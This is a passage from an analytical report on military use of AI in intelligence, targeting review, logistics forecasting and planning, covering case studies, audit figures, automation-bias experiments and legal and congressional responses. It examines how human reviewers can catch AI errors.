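Details also changed as other outlets retold the story. CNN wrote that officials examined a report an analyst had written, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. The same article attributes the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", which makes the sources look more independent of one another than they were. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst, rather than the chatbot, misidentified the cargo. The Chinese-language Global Times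 article adds that the parts were bound for Iran, which most other accounts don't mention. These slips are small and leave the main story intact, but they appeared within about a day, and all the writers could have checked the original.

Withdrawing a false report is therefore harder than sending one. Officials who stopped the boarding would also have needed to find every summary and database that repeated the claim. Otherwise some files might still have listed the ship as a suspected nuclear smuggler, much as the Minab school was still listed as a naval building. A provenance record can help officials find these copies if it also lists the later documents that rely on a statement.

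### How people fail without AI

Global Times reports that some Chinese internet users suspected the US armed forces of blaming a chatbot for weaknesses in their own intelligence work. It also cites the false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and the mistaken bombing of the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The newspaper has an obvious interest in embarrassing Washington, but the examples are fair, because American analysts had built confident cases on weak evidence long before they could use language models.

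Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crises at Stanford University, made much the same point to Keating. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said. She described a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data are and may never ask where they came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

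Repetition can also mislead without AI. In 2017 a cancelled port visit by the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* grew into an international scare about North Korea. The scare began with a press release, and some of the world's best-informed officials repeated the story. Hot Air's *Carried away* (2017) describes ten days of blunders throughout the American national security system, which newspapers and television networks amplified. The American and Chinese governments went into crisis mode.

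Human operators are also slow to undo a false identification once they have started to act on it. The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet after someone falsely identified an aircraft as an anti-ship missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. A ship's crew under missile attack has far less time than an analyst with a manifest, but the incident is still a good reason to check a report before the aircraft take off.

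So the useful comparison is between analysts with and without AI, working from the same material. Some evidence suggests that AI can improve their work. Before the chatbot boom, a Silicon Valley company used AI on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking, and the results far exceeded those of human analysis alone, according to Fortune (2024). That is an impressive gain in finding leads, but a wrong report about a ship can send armed sailors to board it, which is far more serious than an investigator losing an afternoon to a wrong lead.

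A chatbot's errors may be harder to catch than an analyst's. An analyst who is asked where a claim came from will usually know or admit to guessing, but a chatbot may generate a source that sounds right. A single model's errors may also recur in hundreds of offices that use it, whereas two careless analysts will often make different mistakes.

### Checks before anyone acts

According to CNN, different parts of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools with different safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. A standard could be simple. Three checks would have dealt with the irrigation pipe, and probably with the real ship.

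The first is to trace every important claim to its source. Each sentence should cite a specific line of a document, and a person should open the document and read that line. In the pipe example, "aluminium tube" comes from the manifest, and "centrifuge" comes from an article that doesn't mention any ship. This takes minutes. A person needs to do it because a reference supplied by the model can be real and still not support the sentence. Software can reasonably list the sentences that have no reference, so people have more time to check the others.

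The report should also separate observation from inference. "The manifest lists 400 bundles of aluminium tube" is an observation. "We judge, with low confidence, that the tubes may be for centrifuges" is an inference, and the reader should be able to see who made it and what would prove it wrong. Whoever releases the report should compare the final text with the first draft to check whether any "may" or "appears" is missing. A general label such as "prepared with AI" is less useful, because it will soon be on nearly every report and doesn't show which sentences to doubt.

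The strongest check is to have a second analyst work from the raw manifest and intercepts, without seeing the first report, and answer the open question of what the ship is carrying. Someone who has already read "nuclear weapons components" will tend to look for them, and automation bias strengthens that tendency when the words came from a machine. The second analyst should not use the same chatbot, since it might well give the same wrong answer. The analyst also needs clearance for the intercepts, or the check will cover only the public evidence.

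Two analysts can still both be wrong. Smugglers lie on manifests, so both analysts might read a false manifest correctly and clear a ship that is carrying weapons components. A different kind of evidence, such as photographs of the loading or port records, helps. If the intelligence is still thin after that, the analysts should tell the commander plainly that nobody knows what is on board.

A cargo ship moves slowly enough to leave time for a check. At 15 knots it covers only about 83 kilometres in three hours, and a patrol aircraft can keep it in sight while the analysts work. Officers may object that there is no time, and for a rocket launcher that would sometimes be true. The checks would also take little staff time if the rule applied only to reports that could lead to armed action. If a headquarters receives 200 reports a day and five are of that kind, a two-hour check on each would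 take ten hours of work, less than two analysts' shifts.

An overseer could find out whether such checks are routine by asking for the records of the last ten planned boardings. For each one, the records should show when a second person finished examining the raw intelligence and when the first aircraft took off.

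## Judging AI plans for operations and supply

The best way to test a forecast or plan is to compare it with what happens later or to try it out in an exercise. An officer can trace a claim about a ship's cargo to a document, but not a forecast of how many fuel pumps will fail next month.

Armed forces want AI for many planning and supply tasks that do not involve selecting targets, such as predicting demand for spare parts and fuel, spotting machines that are about to break, routing convoys, scheduling transport flights and drafting alternative plans for a commander. Most mistakes in these tasks waste time and money rather than kill people. The evidence is also better than for targeting, because auditors have published accuracy figures for military supply.

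### Forecasts, schedules and drafts

A forecasting program estimates future demand from past demand. If an air force has used about 40 fuel pumps a month for three years, the program will predict about 40 for next month. The forecast can be wrong because data is missing. If the program has records of the orders that bases send in, but not of the stock on their shelves, it can't distinguish a base that has used 60 pumps from one that is ordering 60 to fill an empty storeroom. The forecast can also be wrong because demand changes, as it does when a war starts.

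Optimisation software looks for the best arrangement, such as the cheapest set of flights that delivers everything on time. People must express its goal and limits as numbers, and the program does not account for anything they leave out. The Defense Innovation Unit has worked on software that schedules military transport flights with as few empty legs as possible, which saves fuel. In wartime, though, a half-empty aircraft may be needed to evacuate the wounded.

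Suppose 1,000 tonnes of supplies can go through either of two ports, at $100 a tonne through the western port and $120 through the eastern one. A program that minimises cost will send everything west. If each port has a 10% chance of being closed by an attack, that plan has a 10% chance of delivering nothing. Splitting the cargo equally costs 10% more but reduces that chance to 1%, provided the closures are independent. Maximising expected deliveries instead wouldn't favour the split, because both plans deliver 900 tonnes on average. Someone has to set the program's objective so that receiving nothing counts as far worse than receiving half.

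Language models can write a plan in the correct format, with phases, timings and a paragraph on risk. The plan may read well but still route a convoy over a bridge that can't bear the lorries, because the model doesn't necessarily calculate weights or distances. Ordinary software can check the draft against numerical limits and reject any route with a weak bridge. Obstacles that aren't in any database, such as a mayor who refuses to let lorries through on market day, are harder to catch.

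### How accurate are supply forecasts?

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and stores most of the American armed forces' consumable supplies, from clothing to spare parts. Planning for them is very difficult because 80% of the agency's five million items average no orders in a year. In *Transforming defense logistics planning*, an article on the agency's website, Bella (2026) admits that using past demand as the forecast is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast. The article doesn't define "accurate". Bella also reports that the agency plans adequately for 60% of items, but plans for too much of another 20% and too little of the remaining 20%.

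The armed services' own forecasts are often too inaccurate to help in judging AI supply plans. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the Army's forecasts were on average only 20% accurate in the 2021 fiscal year. The Army overstated its need for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it had not forecast. The other services overstated their needs by $767 million and ordered $355 million of parts without a forecast, according to Executive Gov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review*. Overestimates of one part don't cancel out shortages of another. A later audit found that the Army kept unwanted spares for its M88 recovery vehicle while running short of certain essential ones, according to Minadeo's *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts* (2025).

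Machine learning has brought modest gains so far. In a simulation with 50,000 items, it raised the logistics agency's average forecast accuracy by 3.5% and cut over-forecasting by $102 million. The results were better for delivery times, where a model trained on ten years of purchases was expected to reduce the average error by 32 days. In March 2025, the agency changed 165,000 delivery estimates based on the model's recommendations, though staff did not accept all of them and managers made exceptions.

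Better data may help more than a better model, at least for some items. Bella gives the example of an army that uses ten widgets every week but orders 130 once a quarter. The supplier gets no orders for three months and then a large one, and can't tell whether demand has jumped. If the supplier could see weekly use, it could hold a few weeks' reserve instead of several months'. When the Army shared such data for its Bradley fighting vehicles, simulated accuracy rose by 8% for fast-moving items, though almost 80% of items showed no improvement. Much of the information that planning tools need is still in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, according to CSET.

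Anyone offered an AI forecast should therefore ask how much better it is than assuming that last year's demand will repeat. A supplier who compares the product only with the agency's published forecast could claim a three-point improvement even if the product just repeated last year's demand.

### Twenty essential parts

Forecasts can be good for each part and still be poor for a whole aircraft. Suppose an aircraft has 20 essential parts, and a program forecasts the demand for each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 forecasts are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. To get all 20 right nine times out of ten, the program would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each part.

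A wrong forecast doesn't always ground an aircraft, since some errors leave the squadron with too many parts. If half the errors are of this kind, the chance of having no shortage is about 60% (0.975²⁰). Errors may also have a common cause, such as a sudden rise in flying hours that makes all the forecasts wrong at once. All 20 could then be right nearly 95% of the time, but when they were wrong, the squadron would run short of many parts together, and its mechanics might not be able to borrow them from another aircraft.

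A supplier's average forecast accuracy per part therefore doesn't tell a commander how many aircraft will fly. A more useful measure would be the number of days on which last year's forecasts would have kept every essential part in stock.

### Predictive maintenance

Mechanics traditionally replace parts on a fixed schedule or after they break. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, such as vibration, to forecast failures so that mechanics can replace parts shortly before they fail. The Pentagon spends about $90 billion a year on maintenance and first told the armed services to adopt the method in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services still did not regularly replace parts based on these forecasts, and made 16 recommendations.

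The method has had some impressive successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a faulty gearbox that might have failed within hours and killed both people aboard. The Navy began using a predictive tool in 2019 after a rise in cases of pilots suffering from lack of oxygen or loss of cabin pressure, and says cases have since fallen by about 80%. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since it followed an exceptionally bad period.

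Predictions are useful only if people act on them. During the Navy's first shipboard trial, on the destroyer USS *Mason*, the crew didn't act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The crew responded more often in a second trial, after the developers had corrected the algorithms and coached the sailors. Air Force officials told GAO that they lacked the additional spare parts needed to act on predictions for the KC-135 tanker aircraft.

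False alarms matter less in maintenance than in targeting because they are easy to check. Suppose that five of 1,000 gearboxes are about to fail, and that the software flags four of them along with 20 healthy ones. Its precision is only 17%, which would be far too low for a list of targets, but 24 inspections are worth doing to prevent four possible crashes. The greater danger is the fifth failing gearbox, which the software missed. Service officials were right to tell the auditors that crews must not drop safety-critical scheduled maintenance.

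The armed services have been slower to find out how well predictive maintenance works overall. By January 2026 they had carried out nine of the GAO's recommendations, and six of the seven still open concerned measuring or monitoring results. The Army says it avoided $215 million in costs on its Black Hawk helicopters over six years, but that figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and its aviation officials told the auditors that they lacked the data to show cause and effect. The Army could get a firmer answer by giving the next version of its predictive maintenance tools to half of a group of similar squadrons first and comparing them with the rest.

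The Navy has gone furthest. Among other measures, it aimed to cut unscheduled repairs on its F/A-18 jets from 40% of maintenance in fiscal year 2021 to 20% in 2025. This goal is useful because an auditor can check it without guessing how many breakdowns the software prevented.

### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on AI-generated plans comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers built planning tools at short notice, and the organisers compared the results with those of people working alone. The three experiments in 2025 covered different tasks, so their results don't form a trend.

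| Experiment | Time taken | Options produced | Share judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions | No share published; errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | People: about 16 minutes; software: about 8 seconds | People: 3; software: 10 | No overall share published; one tool 70% |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | People: about 19 minutes; software: under 1 minute | No count published | People: 48%; best tool: 97% |

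In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations, had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and worthwhile. They fought one simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from five teams. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Testing the same people twice removes differences in skill between groups, but practice from the first round may have helped the crews in the second. The organisers could have separated the software's effect from that of practice by having half the crews start with the software.

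DASH-2 involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets that somebody had already chosen. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a 400-fold gain in speed but notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch. The general blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

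In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which is compatible with Claude's remarks if the people's plans had faults too. Henley also writes that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

If 70% of the options are workable, the time saved depends on whether the commander wants all of them checked or just one workable plan. An officer who needed two minutes to check each option would take 20 minutes for all ten, longer than the human team took to write its three. If she wanted only one workable plan and could recognise it, she would find it in about three minutes on average. Producing more options soon stops helping. Two of the tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an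 hour, and at two minutes per solution, one tool's output would take 200 hours to check.

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel tackled broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the people's. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, later gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified stand-ins for what staff normally use.

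The winning company had prepared for the test by cleaning up all the data and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters in a war may not have anyone free to do that. Still, the best tools retained all of the about 20 pages of background that everyone received, while people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

Comparing the best tool with people in general also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and the judges look at 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will typically be about 93%, purely by luck. The Air Force could remove this effect by publishing every tool's score or by testing the winner again on new problems. It would also help to know who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from software.

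DASH-3 was a weak test of the fault that Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The organisers saw no hallucinations, but a plan can be free of false facts and still include the wrong weapon for a cloudy day. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That seems a fairer description of how a staff might use these tools than the 97% figure.

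Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing possible plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that people can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors and nobody checking its work, 67% of the final orders would be free of error.

The Air Force ran further experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes one in May, from which Ohlund reported faster decisions before the analysis was complete. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers one in July, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. It quotes the research lead as saying that a well-designed tool can free some of an operator's mental capacity. That would be valuable if operators used that capacity to examine the plans more carefully.

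### Maven and the transport commands

After the war with Iran disrupted the routes it depends on, US Transportation Command made more use of AI in its planning, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Its head, General Randall Reed, had already wanted to expand the command's use of AI, including Maven. The Air Force also tried such software in flight during a 2025 Pacific exercise, where it helped C-130 transport crews keep up with changes to their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

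These accounts show that commands are adopting the tools, but not whether the tools improve results. Transportation Command presumably records when each cargo was due and when it arrived, so it could publish the share that arrived on time before and after it adopted the tools. It would preferably compare similar routes, because a war makes almost any comparison with the previous year unfair.

The U.S. Army is also linking supply data to operational planning. Its Weapon System 360 tool shows commanders their parts, suppliers and bottlenecks, and the Army's *5 ways AMC is transforming how the Army sustains the fight* says the tool will soon work with Maven. A planner could then see immediately that a proposed operation needs more missiles than the nearest base holds. But if the stock figure is wrong, the error could spread into the operational plan, where people might not think to question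 it.

### Which supply errors can staff correct?

If a base receives 400 pumps instead of 40, staff will notice and can return the extra pumps, correct the order and find out why the forecast was wrong. In a shortage, they can use a reserve, borrow from another base or take a part from a vehicle that is already out of action. Because these errors can be corrected, a commander can reasonably let software reorder pumps without human approval, but should not let it approve a strike, which cannot be undone.

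Correcting errors takes time, however, and 70% of the logistics agency's stocked items take more than six months to arrive from the supplier. A shortage that staff discover on the first day of a short war could therefore outlast the fighting. Some errors leave even less time for correction. A tanker aircraft in the wrong place can't help a jet running out of fuel over the sea, and an air-defence battery that has run out of missiles can't wait for the next delivery.

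Other errors stay hidden until it's too late to fix them. A database may list 200 missiles at a base when 80 of them have expired, and the software will still plan as if all 200 were usable. Somebody has to open the crates and check, and should start with the items that are slowest to replace and would be needed soonest in an attack.

### When a delivery looks like preparation for an attack

A supply mistake can also do harm because of how it looks to outsiders. Suppose a clerk in the invented air force enters an order for bombs twice. The forecasting program treats the duplicate as doubled demand at a base near the border and predicts that demand will stay high. The scheduling program books night trains because they are cheapest, and adds fuel and extra guards to match the bombs. A language model drafts the orders and calls them "routine replenishment". Each office sees a normal request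 and approves it.

Analysts in the neighbouring country see munitions trains arriving at night, followed by fuel lorries, but they can't see the duplicate order. A country planning an air attack would make much the same movements, so the analysts would be right to worry, and their government might put its forces on alert. The first country, unaware of its mistake, would then see an unexplained alert across the border. The danger is greater if either country has nuclear weapons.

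Scheduling programs usually aim to reduce cost and delivery time, which don't reflect any of this. The air force could set a limit on the munitions and fuel that may move to bases near the border without approval from an officer who knows the political situation. The limit should apply to the total over several weeks, because ten deliveries, each small enough to pass, could together look like a build-up. In a copy of the system, testers could enter an order for ten times the usual quantity and see who stops it.

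The error is much easier to fix by stopping the trains before they leave. Once the bombs are at the base, the air force could telephone its neighbour and explain that it was a clerical error, but a country preparing a surprise attack might say the same. Removing the bombs would take several more nights of trains and loading crews, and the first satellite images might not show which way the bombs were going.

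## Whether human reviewers can catch the errors

Several people approved the duplicate order for bombs. None of them was careless, but the request looked normal to each of them. The same can happen when an officer reviews a target nominated for attack. To overrule the software, she needs time to examine the case, evidence that didn't come from the software, training in how it tends to fail, and the authority to stop the strike. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decisions covers only the last of these.

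### How long a review takes

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. To finish within a day, a headquarters would need about 21 people working at all times, or 63 people in total on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review the list in under six hours.

A list of 1,000 targets would match the first day of the war with Iran and take 500 hours to review at half an hour each. But staff can review fixed sites in advance, and spread over a month the work would occupy only about two people, so lack of time is a poor excuse for a hasty review of a building. Over the whole campaign, about 340 strikes a day would have needed 170 hours of daily review, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which is about the size of the whole targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. A headquarters that used software to cut its staff to 20 would have to double that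 number to review the output properly.

Reviewers can also rush without anyone telling them to. Suppose five reviewers each spend five minutes per nomination, so they handle 60 an hour. New software then lets their colleagues send them 80 an hour. After six hours, 120 nominations are waiting, which is two hours' work, and somebody senior is asking about the delay. The reviewers can keep up only by cutting each review to 3 minutes 45 seconds.

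### What gets past a reviewer

More time helps reviewers only if they have useful evidence to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will approve the other 20, or 2% of the original list. If deferring to the software halves their catch rate, they will approve 60, or 6%. If they check each nomination against the same bad record that misled the software, they may approve nearly all 100. The reviews of the Minab school failed in much the same way.

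Most real lists would contain a mixture of errors. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from misread images and 40 from old records, and a reviewer with the usual files catches 80% of the image errors and none of the record errors.

| Who reviews the 1,000 nominations | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the usual files | 48 | 52 |
| Two reviewers, both with the usual files | 58 | 42 |
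| Two reviewers, one of whom also has fresh evidence that exposes 80% of the old records | 90 | 10 |

A second approval is a much more useful check when the second reviewer has seen information that the first did not. An official who cites the approval of every strike by three officers as a safeguard should be able to describe what each officer examines.

Older planning methods provided some of this variety without anyone designing it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. AI's reasoning, he says, is almost impossible to follow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that people who double-check AI can catch every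 mistake.

A reviewer can't retrace everything a model did, but she can often check its conclusion another way. To find out whether a shed belongs to a farm co-operative, she could look it up in the land registry or ask someone who knows the town. This works for claims about what a place is, but much less well for a claim, based on phone calls, that a particular man is probably a militant, since there may be no simple fact to look up.

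### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. People may act on a wrong output, or they may miss something because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a middling background and fell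 to 16% among those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it too much. That may be true, but half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often sensible. The participants also had good reason to want help, because they had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. A trained image analyst would have more reason to keep their first answer.

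In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the civilians in 9%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, according to the study's statistical model.

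The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct advice, about 45% of rounds, is probably misleading. Taken at face value, it would make too much distrust far more common than too much trust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count for the cadets is 516, nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, many of the "rejections" are correct answers that didn't need changing.

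It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but background in AI made no detectable difference in the statistical model. They had also scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the civilians, but they still did better after the model allowed for this. Military training may well help, but the experiment can't show which part of it does. The cadets also took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Honest information about a system's test results could therefore help a trained reviewer decide when to doubt it.

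Officers in a headquarters would probably defer to the software more than the participants in these experiments did. The participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer usually sees the software's label first. The cadets had no commander waiting for their answer, and they took part for a few bonus points in a course. The experiment also couldn't measure how often people miss something that the software fails to flag. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI models in general reveal little about how people use them under stress and within a chain of command. It adds that many language models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them.

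More accurate software can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct nominations in a row has little reason to study the next one. Fewer errors may still get through overall. If the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the share of nominations that are wrong and approved drops from 2% to 1.2%. But a supplier who assumed that reviewers would still catch 80% of errors would promise 0.4%, a third of the real figure.

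### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of reviewers deferring to targeting software comes from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*. In April 2024 it described how Israel's army used Lavender, the system that scores people as possible militants, in the first months of the war in Gaza. According to The Conversation, the account relies on six unnamed intelligence sources, whose testimony the magazine shared with the Guardian.

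Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of possible targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024). Sources said the army let officers adopt the list without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source described the reviewers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They did this despite knowing about 10% of the system's choices were errors, according to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024).

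If those figures are right, about 3,700 people on the longest list were there by mistake. Checking that a target is male removes women from the list, but a man wrongly listed because of his phone or contacts will always pass. If 200 of the 3,700 were women, the check would have caught about 5% of the errors. The 10% figure may also be too low, because it depends on whom the army counted as a militant. The data behind the system included some civil defence workers, and the system sometimes marked people only loosely connected to a militant group. Another system reportedly alerted the army when people on the list returned home, often to their families, so an attack on a misidentified person could kill a whole household.

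The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and said its tools help analysts gather and analyse information, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It also said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify a target. But the previous November it had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a page in the AI Incident Database.

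Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about the seconds-long reviews on a later Washington Post investigation. Fortune could not verify the sources' claims. The army replied by describing a rule that, according to the sources, officers didn't need to follow. Israel probably used software to score people, since the sources describe it in detail and the army has admitted to something similar. The 20-second figure is less certain. It may have been typical of some units in the first weeks, when the pressure was greatest, and one officer's quick approval may have followed an hour's work by someone else. If the system recorded when each officer opened and approved a file, the army could settle the question by publishing the median time.

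### Air-defence crews under pressure

Three earlier disasters show how people behave around automated combat systems when they have only minutes to act. None involved modern AI, and the systems followed rules that engineers had written. The crews were defending themselves against what they believed was an attack, so they were much more hurried than people reviewing a list of buildings.

In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected the correct output of their Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time and expected an attack from the air.

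During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in separate accidents, killing three airmen. The error began when the system failed to recognise the jets as friendly. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and technical failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

In December 2024, the crew of the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet over the Red Sea, and their second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. By one account of the Navy's investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The crew on duty didn't clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18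 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. Elsewhere in the group, a legal officer noticed that a supposed missile carried the blue marking of a friendly aircraft.

Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have saved the airliner in 1988, because that crew needed to believe the display. The *Gettysburg*'s crew needed to know which parts of their display were reliable that night. A targeting officer would benefit from the same kind of information, such as that the drone feed is an hour old or that nobody has confirmed what a site is used for since 2019.

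The Navy's investigation also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members challenging a decision that looks wrong. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It was right to do both, because neither better software nor sailors more willing to speak up would have been enough alone.

### What the law of war requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If they are in doubt about whether a school or other place normally used by civilians is being used for military purposes, they must presume it isn't. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both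 accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty depends partly on how much time there is. A planner with a month can do far more checking than a crew facing a missile. Software that saves time should therefore raise the standard, because it makes more checking practicable. A commander who spends all the saved time on extra targets can't convincingly argue later that there was no time to verify them. The law requires feasible verification for each attack, even if striking faster would end the war sooner and save lives overall.

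The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support software could help commanders protect civilians by gathering more information more quickly. It also warns that the software could lead them into wrong decisions and violations of the law of war. It says these systems should support human judgement without replacing it, and that people remain responsible for the legal decisions. This principle is reasonable, but the ICRC sets no minimum for how long reviewers should have or what share of errors they should catch, so a headquarters can't be measured against it.

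Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further and wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting. It argues that automation bias and opaque models weaken a person's ability to apply the law, and that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states start treating probabilities as legal assessments. This is a real danger, because an officer can't tell from a score of 90 whether an attack would be lawful. That also depends on who else is in the building and what the strike would achieve. But a moratorium broad enough to cover all software might also stop staff from using it to spot civilians, as Maven did with the shepherd.

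### American policy and the proposals in Congress

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers weapons, not software that only recommends targets. Even for weapons, the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The wording alone would not rule out a 20-second review.

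On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. A Senate amendment would limit the changes by keeping people involved in the kill chain, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would close the most obvious gap by extending the directive to systems that support or "materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a store of information on failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators find out whether reviewers had any real chance of catching an error. The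 Senate draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

A separate House bill, introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, contains the most specific rule. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence systems would be exempt. That is understandable, given how little time their crews have, but the exemption would probably cover systems like those in the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases.

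On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on whether human approval is enough. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that approval by a person might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None were from the Pentagon or Palantir, which could have been asked how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. The commission can draw attention to a problem, but the armed services committees are better placed to get those figures because they write the defence bill.

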